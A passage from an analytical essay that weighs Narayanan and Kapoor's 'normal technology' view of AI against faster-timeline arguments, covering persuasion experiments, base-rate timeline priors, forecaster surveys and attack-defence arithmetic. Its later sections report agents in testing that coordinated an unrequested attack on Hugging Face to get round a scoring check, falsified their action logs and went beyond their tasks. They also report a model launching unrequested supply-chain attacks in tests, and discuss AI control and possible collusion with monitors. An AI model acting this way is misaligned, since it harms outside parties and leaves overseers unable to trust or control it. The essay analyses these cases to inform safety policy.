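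The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

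This experiment comes closest to the terms of the prediction but doesn't meet them, because giving away money is against a person's interest only in the narrowest financial sense. Many donors want to help children and would be glad to be asked, and the most they could lose was a pound. A policy opinion is even further from the prediction, because nobody has to act on it. A direct test would need a choice that leaves people worse off by their own standards, such as a bad investment. Such a test would be hard to run ethically if the losses were large.

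The typed format also favoured the AI, since canvassers usually talk to people. Experienced salespeople or negotiators might have done better than the groups in the study. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

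The results are nevertheless strong evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could not have beaten world-champion debaters by more than four points or tripled the effect of professional fundraisers. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain why the limit is lower when the target stands to lose by being persuaded. One plausible explanation is that people are more careful with their own money and safety than with an opinion about policy.

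Narayanan and Kapoor defended both predictions in their 2025 guide, before these results. They replied to Alexander that he had treated human ability as purely biological, whereas they count tools as part of it, so better AI can raise human ability as well as machine ability. This defence applies to forecasting, where people can consult an AI before they answer, and to a debater who lets an AI write the messages. But the person the debater is trying to persuade gains nothing from the debater's AI, and would need an AI adviser too.

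## How much evidence confidence in a late arrival needs

A forecaster can accept most of the arguments for slow progress, expect AGI around 2060, and still think there is a one in five chance of it by 2040. The year 2060 is the forecaster's median, so AGI is as likely to come before it as after, and we can infer little from it about the next ten years. Anyone who wants to ignore the possibility of AGI needs the much stronger claim that it will almost certainly not arrive in the period they are planning for.

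Many experts hold roughly the forecaster's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the experts gave a 25% chance of its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These products are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

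The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. The experts thought the most likely outcome was level 8, "technology of the century", which includes electricity. This is the level that the normal-technology view implies, but on average they gave it only a 35% chance. They gave a combined 35% to the two levels above it, which Silver illustrates with agriculture and the rise of humans.

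Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a comparable range of dates. The AI Futures Project reports that it could not get them to name a probability of transformative AI by any particular year. Alexander and his colleagues guess that Narayanan and Kapoor have 50 to 100 years in mind, because the two compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, which suggests a late date too. But neither the guess nor the forecast gives a probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next ten years.

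### Seventy years without AGI

Researchers have tried and failed to build AGI for 70 years, since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. That record alone is enough to calculate a rough probability of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the probability never reaches 0 or 1.

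After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is therefore 1 in 72, and the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73, and so on. The chance of AGI within ten years is:

1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 ≈ 12%

The same calculation gives 22% for the next twenty years. After a long period of failure, success next year is unlikely, but the chance of success within a decade is still about one in eight.

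The rule is obviously far too optimistic at the start. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Its estimates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the 91% to 99%. That choice matters little now, since it changes the ten-year figure only from 12.3% to 12.5%. The starting date still matters, though. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, would get a ten-year figure of 27%.

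### Davidson's refinement

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a more sensible first guess. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. If someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 1 in N chance in its first year, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next k years is:

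k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table uses n = 70 to bring the calculation up to 2026. Its second column shows how late the person in 1956 must have expected AGI to arrive.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Year by which AGI seemed as likely as not | Within 10 years of 2026 | Within 20 years of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 12% | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 2005 | 7.8% | 14% |
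| 1 in 100 | 2055 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 2255 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2955 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. He bases this on comparisons between AGI and other achievements. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, in a median of 75 years, which suggests a fairly high chance. But fields were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one to succeed within a decade, which suggests a chance below 1 in 100. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he considers them the least informative comparison. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

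Counting calendar years also ignores research effort. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. He sets the first guess so that the answer stays the same as before for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, so it counts as roughly two and a half times as many attempts per year as that field would. With his central value, this raises the ten-year figure for 2026 from 2.6% to about 5%. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest model gives still higher figures, because computing power has grown even faster.

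Davidson combined these methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of his method, called the whole approach useless because AGI research had no clear-cut first trial. This criticism is fair if one takes the 8% as a measurement. The method is more useful as a check on confidence, because it shows what someone would have to believe to defend a very low figure.

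### Getting below 5%

Suppose someone estimates the probability of AGI within ten years from the record of failure alone, measured in calendar years. To get a probability below 5%, they would have to have thought in 1956 that AGI was unlikely to arrive before about 2076. To get below 1%, they would have to have thought it unlikely before about 2876. Few people could have had good grounds for a forecast that far ahead.

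An earlier starting date also lowers the figure. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one could start counting in 5000 BC. Davidson gives ancient years less weight because technology changed far more slowly then. Depending on the weighting, history before 1956 adds between 139 and 220 failures, which reduces even Laplace's 12% to between 3% and 5%. This is a reasonable way to reach a low figure, but the result is still well above zero.

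Otherwise, one needs specific evidence that AGI is far away. Lowering the probability of AGI within ten years from 12% to 5% takes evidence that is about 2.7 times as likely to appear if AGI is more than ten years away as it is if AGI arrives sooner. Lowering the probability to 1% takes evidence with a ratio of 14.

The mechanisms behind the slow view vary a lot in how strongly they support a late arrival. Slow adoption and economic bottlenecks would look much the same whether AGI was five years away or fifty, because they mostly affect what happens after a capable system exists. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strong AGI has to learn from real workplaces, slow adoption would delay its arrival too. Unreliability delays dependable work by only a few years if present trends hold. Limits on how far AI can surpass people also matter little here, since AGI only has to match people.

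The best evidence for a late arrival is that no one has shown a model that keeps learning through months of work, and that computing power will probably grow more slowly. These could plausibly supply a factor of 2.7 on their own. But the steady rise of Epoch's index, the results in mathematics and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed are evidence against a late arrival. Even someone who starts from Davidson's 2.6% would end up above 5% after seeing evidence that is only twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't.

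Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because his method ignored how far the best AI systems of 2021 were from AGI. The correction for this was large then but should be much smaller now. A probability of about 5% that AGI arrives in the next ten years is still defensible, especially for strong AGI, but 1% would need much better evidence than any of the mechanisms has so far provided.

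### What forecasters mean by AGI

Surveys reflect everything the forecasters know, including recent progress, but the dates depend on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system brilliant at law and engineering but poor at teaching would not count. The superforecasters on the panel also gave an 80% chance of such a system before 2100, with a slightly earlier median of 2047 if it comes by then.

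The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This differs slightly from asking whether AGI will exist, because panellists might disagree about a system for years after its release. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of an earlier question framed in a similar way.

Other forecasters give earlier dates. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Narayanan and Kapoor note the criticism, however, that researchers who choose to answer such surveys may not be typical. On Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", so changing the definition moved the date by about four years.

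The *AI 2027* forecasters also give early dates, even though they mean strong AGI. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When they published their scenario seven months earlier, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls its latest change slight. The first milestone in the project's model is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

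People who have studied the question full-time for years thus moved their medians by two to four years within seven months. This is a sensible response to new evidence, but it also shows that nobody should rely much on a particular date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and *AI 2027* are decades apart on the median, yet neither gives grounds for treating the chance of AGI before 2040 as negligible.

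Helen Toner pointed out in a 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, that even people known as sceptics now often expect human-level AI within a decade or two. Karpathy, for example, put AGI about ten years away in his interview, where he was arguing against the enthusiasts. Policies on schools, power grids and pensions routinely look further ahead than that. The shift is only weak evidence that AGI is near, because sceptics can follow fashion too. But it means that few prominent critics of short timelines can be cited in support of ignoring AGI altogether.

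### Errors in both directions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

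Something similar happened during the institute's 2026 survey, which asked experts to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's test by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The same experts' median prediction for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Starting from the May result, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in less than ten months if it doubled every seven months, or in less than six if it doubled every four months, as it has recently.

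Many predictions have also erred in the other direction, by being too early. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was just as premature. Both men knew the technology well and were right that it would improve, but they still got the timing wrong.

Forecasters were too cautious about test scores and too hopeful about machines taking over whole jobs, and these errors don't simply cancel out. Since the institute defines AGI by performance across whole jobs, the failed promises about cars and radiology are the closer comparison. But AGI also needs the kind of difficult reasoning that arrived sooner than forecasters expected. All these examples are a few memorable cases rather than a fair sample of predictions. They justify a wider range of dates, which raises the chance of an early arrival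 as well as a late one.

### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on numbers like these. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to justify a probability to people who doubt it. They examine three ways to justify one, mainly for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

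A forecaster can use past cases, as a car insurer does with the records of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no such reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing useful about it from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster can also use a reliable model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts because they know how frequency varies with size. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

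That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The high end of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

A good track record also cannot show whom to believe about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better one had the better Brier score. By the same method, the number falls to roughly 100,000 if they answer the same questions, which is still far too many to collect in practice.

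These arguments are much stronger against extinction estimates than against estimates of when AGI will arrive. About a hundred questions are usually enough to show that a forecaster is giving 5% to events that happen 15% of the time, and predictions about the next stages of AI can be checked within a few years. The reference classes for AGI are poor, as Davidson admits, but researchers in other fields have at least set ambitious technical goals and reached them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree.

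They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible for estimates of extinction risk. But experts and superforecasters from the same tournament far underestimated the chance of rapid progress on the Mathematical Olympiad, so we can't assume they generally exaggerate.

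Unreliable probabilities cannot support confidence that AGI will arrive soon or that it will arrive late. If nobody can estimate the chance of AGI within ten years, nobody can show that it is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently decline to give a number, but then they cannot use their expectation of slow progress to treat fast progress as negligible.

### Speculative risks

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing how events will unfold, and more observation would remove little of it. They consider catastrophic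 misalignment a speculative risk.

Alexander replies that nuclear war doesn't fit the distinction. Forecasters disagree about it too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Forecasters can start from the single nuclear conflict of the past 80 years, but they must then use judgement to adjust for present circumstances. Someone with perfect foresight would put each risk, nuclear war or AI, at 0% or 100%. Alexander accepts that AI is the harder case, but he too thinks the difference is one of degree.

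His second example is the early spread of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a disagreement between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were rare and the parameters would probably change. The growthers were right. Alexander recalls people insisting that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the prediction relied on assumptions. He thinks people who dismiss speculative risks make the same mistake of treating great uncertainty as safety.

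One pandemic cannot show that growthers are usually right. Cowen noted Tetlock's finding that base rates often beat expert opinion, and Alexander mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a scare that came to nothing. COVID-19 was also easier to extrapolate than AI, because each new case was an instance of the thing people feared, whereas a longer time horizon in programming is only indirect evidence of AGI. But the pandemic does show that one cannot safely wait for certainty when something is growing exponentially.

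Narayanan and Kapoor's definition also gives a reason not to ignore speculative risks. If research can show whether a risk is zero, that research is worth doing. Astronomers kept observing YR4 until they knew whether it was a danger, rather than dismissing it because the danger might have been zero.

### Waiting for a clear warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for experts to agree that AGI is close may wait too long. He cited experiments in which people in a room filling with smoke often did nothing if those around them stayed calm. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that leaving will not look foolish. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI because he thought experts would disagree about how close it was until very late.

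Yudkowsky adds that even inventors can be wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky chose this example with hindsight, and many people who said "fifty years" about other inventions were right or even too optimistic, so it doesn't show that AGI is near. But experts can sincerely feel that something is remote just before it happens, as Wright did, so that feeling is weak evidence.

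### Observations that would separate the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor expect new benchmark records. Evidence favors one view over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that view, so capability results like these barely count against the claim that AI's impact will be slow. That is reasonable for a claim about the economy. But the forecast that strong AGI is far away is a claim about capability, so rapid gains should count against it.

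Both groups have accepted tests in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, but that test would come too late to be useful. They are also working with the *AI 2027* team on measures that could show earlier which future is coming.

For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance if it achieved various hypothetical results. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but asking people in advance what they would conclude from a result makes it harder for them to explain the result away.

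The following observations, drawn from the points on which the two sides disagree, could be made by the end of 2028.

| What to observe | If AGI is near | If AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research when staff and computing grow no faster than before | Keeps accelerating | Levels off |
| Research papers by AI agents, graded by specialists who don't know who wrote them | Accepted about as often as people's | Mostly rejected for poor judgement |
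| An AI agent that spends six months in one workplace | Learns from corrections like a new employee | Keeps repeating mistakes unless people rewrite its instructions |
| Training on problems a computer can check | Also improves management, teaching and other work that is hard to grade | Helps mainly in mathematics and programming |
| Companies that stop checking their agents' work | See no more faults than before | See more faults and bring human review back |

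The pace of research would be the most informative evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, given their concession about recursive self-improvement. AI learning from feedback in one workplace would come next, because they think strong AGI depends on such feedback. Faster chatbot adoption or rising unemployment would be less useful, since either could happen with AI well short of AGI.

Suppose one of these signs has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if AGI is coming within ten years, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Someone who starts at Laplace's 12% should go up to 36% if the sign appears and down to about 6% if it doesn't. If two such independent signs both fail to appear, the figure falls to 3%. The 60% and 15% are illustrative, but anyone confident of a late arrival could write down their own numbers now and check them in 2028.

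## Whether slow adoption also slows the dangers

Waiting until 2028 for such signs is more comfortable if AI can do little harm in the meantime. Slow adoption offers some reassurance. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys the data on all of them. This could happen only after very wide adoption. They also expect adoption to expose systems that take instructions too literally. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

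A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For AI that acts against its developers' wishes, they rely on controlling the system, whatever its aims, by restricting what it can reach, watching what it does and stopping it if it misbehaves. They could therefore be wrong about the dangers even if they are right that the economy will adopt AI slowly.

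### When half the time is good enough

In a July 2026 Financial Times column with Sarah O'Connor, which India's chief economic adviser summarises in Mint, John Burn-Murdoch argues that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes useful for most work. It needs only a reasonable chance, say one in two, of succeeding at the software tasks involved in hacking to be dangerous on a large scale, but to replace workers it has to succeed nearly every time at a wide range of tasks, many of which involve people or the physical world.

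An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a worker often has to get every step right. The table compares five independent attempts at an attack with a ten-step job.

| Chance of success each time | At least one success in five attempts | Ten steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | almost never |
| 50% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because attacks have steps too. If each step had a 50% chance of success, an attacker who had to start again after every failure would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of completing a ten-step attack. An attacker who could repeat just the failed step would need only about 20 tries in total. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends a great deal on whether anyone notices the failures.

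Suppose each step works with probability p, and each failed try has a probability d of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. The attacker's chance of getting through a step is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 50%, a ten-step attack has these chances of success:

| Chance that the defender notices a failed try | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 11% |
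| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

A company could also let AI retry tasks it gets wrong, but someone would have to notice the mistakes first. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse, whereas a hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Burn-Murdoch's asymmetry therefore holds best where failure does the attacker little harm and success is easy to recognise, as with hacking poorly monitored computers.

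The attempts also have to be independent. If a model could always break into half of all networks and never into the other half, five attempts on one network would still have only a 50% chance of success. One attempt on each of five networks would have a 97% chance of at least one success. AI that works only half the time is therefore more useful to criminals who will rob anyone than to an enemy who wants to disable a particular power grid.

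O'Connor concludes that AI may already be dangerous but not yet dependable enough for many uses, and asks whether developers should work on reliability instead of greater ability. The adviser objects in Mint that raising the success rate of useful tasks does not lower the success rate of dangerous ones. Better reliability could also help attackers. If it raised the success rate per step from 50% to 90%, an attacker who could not retry would complete ten steps 35% of the time instead of 0.1%.

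### New attackers, slow defenders

Thompson accepts the slow view of jobs but not of risks. He considers contests between attack and defence, such as lockpicks against locks, a normal result of new technology. He worries instead about dangerous abilities that developers don't foresee.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that computer security has already adapted to tools with superhuman abilities. Fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Defenders can also block attacks at several points outside an AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud.

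But early attacks on the internet did serious damage before defences improved. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, Azeem Azhar (2026) recalls that a Cornell student released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, in November 1988. It spread far more widely than he intended and infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. Computer scientists set up an emergency response team afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that later worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

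A fuzzer also only finds flaws, and a person still has to work out how to exploit them and carry out the rest of the attack. An AI agent may be able to do those steps too. The comparison with fuzzers is therefore good evidence that defenders can benefit from powerful tools, but weaker evidence about what happens when far fewer attackers need skill.

Slow adoption may even make the danger worse. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among today's poorly defended systems. Their own economic argument implies that such organisations are the slowest to change how they work. A criminal can try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital has to find money and staff and check that a security update won't disrupt its equipment. Makers of browsers and operating systems can shorten the delay by fixing a flaw once for many users, but the fix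 protects only those who install it.

Recent tests suggest that attackers' tools are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so one success can reach many victims. At these rates, five independent runs would have an 82% chance of producing at least one such attack with Astra and a 28% chance with Sol.

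These percentages reflect both ability and inclination, since a run in which the model could have attacked but didn't counts as no attack. Someone who asked for an attack might succeed more often. But a simulation cannot show how many attempts a watchful defender would stop in practice.

By September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had become more worried about computer security. They now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they see enough evidence to justify urgent action. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. They thus concede much of Thompson's argument about unforeseen abilities. They still disagree with him about the remedy, and want to identify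 specific risks and build defences against each.

### Biology punishes failure

A failed attempt sets an attacker back further in biology than in hacking. It uses up time and supplies, and a beginner may have no idea what went wrong, so AI advice that is right half the time should help less in biology. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments and suppliers can intervene as an attacker tries to acquire these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

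The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. The only randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices do biology lab work found no significant effect. But it used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable result for the much stronger models of 2026.

A trial of this kind can also miss a real effect if few novices succeed either way. If 5 out of 100 people succeeded without AI and 10 out of 100 with it, the doubled success rate would not be statistically significant. A trial with novices also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill that novices lack. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about the chance that one capable group succeeds. That chance matters because a single success in biology could be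 catastrophic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these cases a person intends the harm. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no one had told them to. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on practice tasks in environments it believed were isolated. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

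METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received practice tasks that were impossible by mistake and began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. One agent coordinated much of this work by assigning jobs to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

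METR concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked an outside company were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described them as trying to steal the solutions. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and the attack was largely an attempt to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it.

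The agents' reasoning shows that they joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to an extract that a reader quotes in the comments on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

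The investigation had limits, which leave more doubt about the agents' motives than about the scale of what they did. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text discloses. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that plane crash investigators have.

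OpenAI was also slow to notice. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The incident is hard to reconcile with a main idea in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while companies develop it. No customer was using these agents for the task, and the harm happened during the kind of testing that should reveal dangerous behaviour before deployment. Slow adoption does not reduce risks during development and evaluation, and Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that they paid too little attention to them.

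The attack was not unique. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. These counts depend on how hard companies look and how much they disclose, so we cannot tell from them whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

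Some critics object to describing the agents as "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an investigation focused on the models' behaviour could build OpenAI's defence for it. They want the inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general to examine how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. They seem right about responsibility, but a company can be negligent and its agents badly misaligned at the same time, and preventing the next incident may require fixing both.

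### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard. They had in mind methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system only the access it needs for its task and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, Alexander agrees that control is valuable, but mainly while AI is close to human ability. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password will usually keep out everyone except the Mossad, which nothing will stop. Ordinary computer security works because people know which parts of their system they can trust, attackers spend limited resources on any one victim, and hackers cannot overturn the legal order. Alexander thinks a hostile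 superintelligence would break all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies already face adversaries that break them, so as well as securing their computers they try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally answered that people can use AI for defence too, so they compare AI with people who also have it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that defenders are well placed to solve, because defenders can inspect the inside of the system they are testing and use other AI systems to detect deception.

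This answer depends on safeguards failing independently. Five safeguards that each miss half of all attacks let only about 3% through if their failures are independent, but 50% if they all miss the same half. A clever adversary will look for the attack that every safeguard misses, which is in effect Alexander's point about the Mossad. Safeguards that consist of similar AI models may also share weaknesses, or even cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch. The agents at OpenAI cooperated although the company had meant to keep them apart. None of them was guarding the others, so the incident doesn't show that AI guards would cooperate with the systems they watch, but it is a reason not to assume that they won't.

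In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra spending on control would do more good than extra spending on alignment. But they no longer make control sound easy. They write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

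They also see support for their view in how the incidents came to light. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public learned of their behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, as one would expect if AI becomes dangerous gradually and people have time to react. But we only know about the incidents that somebody discovered, so agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the record. OpenAI did not identify even these clumsy ones until their victim had raised the alarm.

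The attack therefore does little to settle the disagreement with Alexander, which is about much more capable systems. It shows that today's agents can knowingly go beyond their instructions, so it would be reckless to rely on alignment alone, and that a leading company can fail to apply controls it already has. It does not show whether good controls would hold against an AI that could find weaknesses in them better than its makers could.

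The failure to apply known controls is itself a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they had expected market forces to do much to make companies apply them. Their main example was self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious company, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after a worse safety record and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But when a car crashes, everyone can see who made it, and customers and regulators can respond at once. OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test, which had no customers who could leave. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want laws that make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and standards for how these companies run themselves.

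## What happens when policy rests on the wrong assumption

Clear liability for AI companies would be useful whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Many other policies make sense in only one of those cases, and governments have to choose before anyone knows which is true. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn that compromise is unlikely to solve this, because a defence against one set of risks can make another set worse. For example, free access to powerful models helps hospitals and small firms defend themselves if AI is an ordinary technology, but could give anyone an uncontrollable system if it is not.

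### Six approaches to policy

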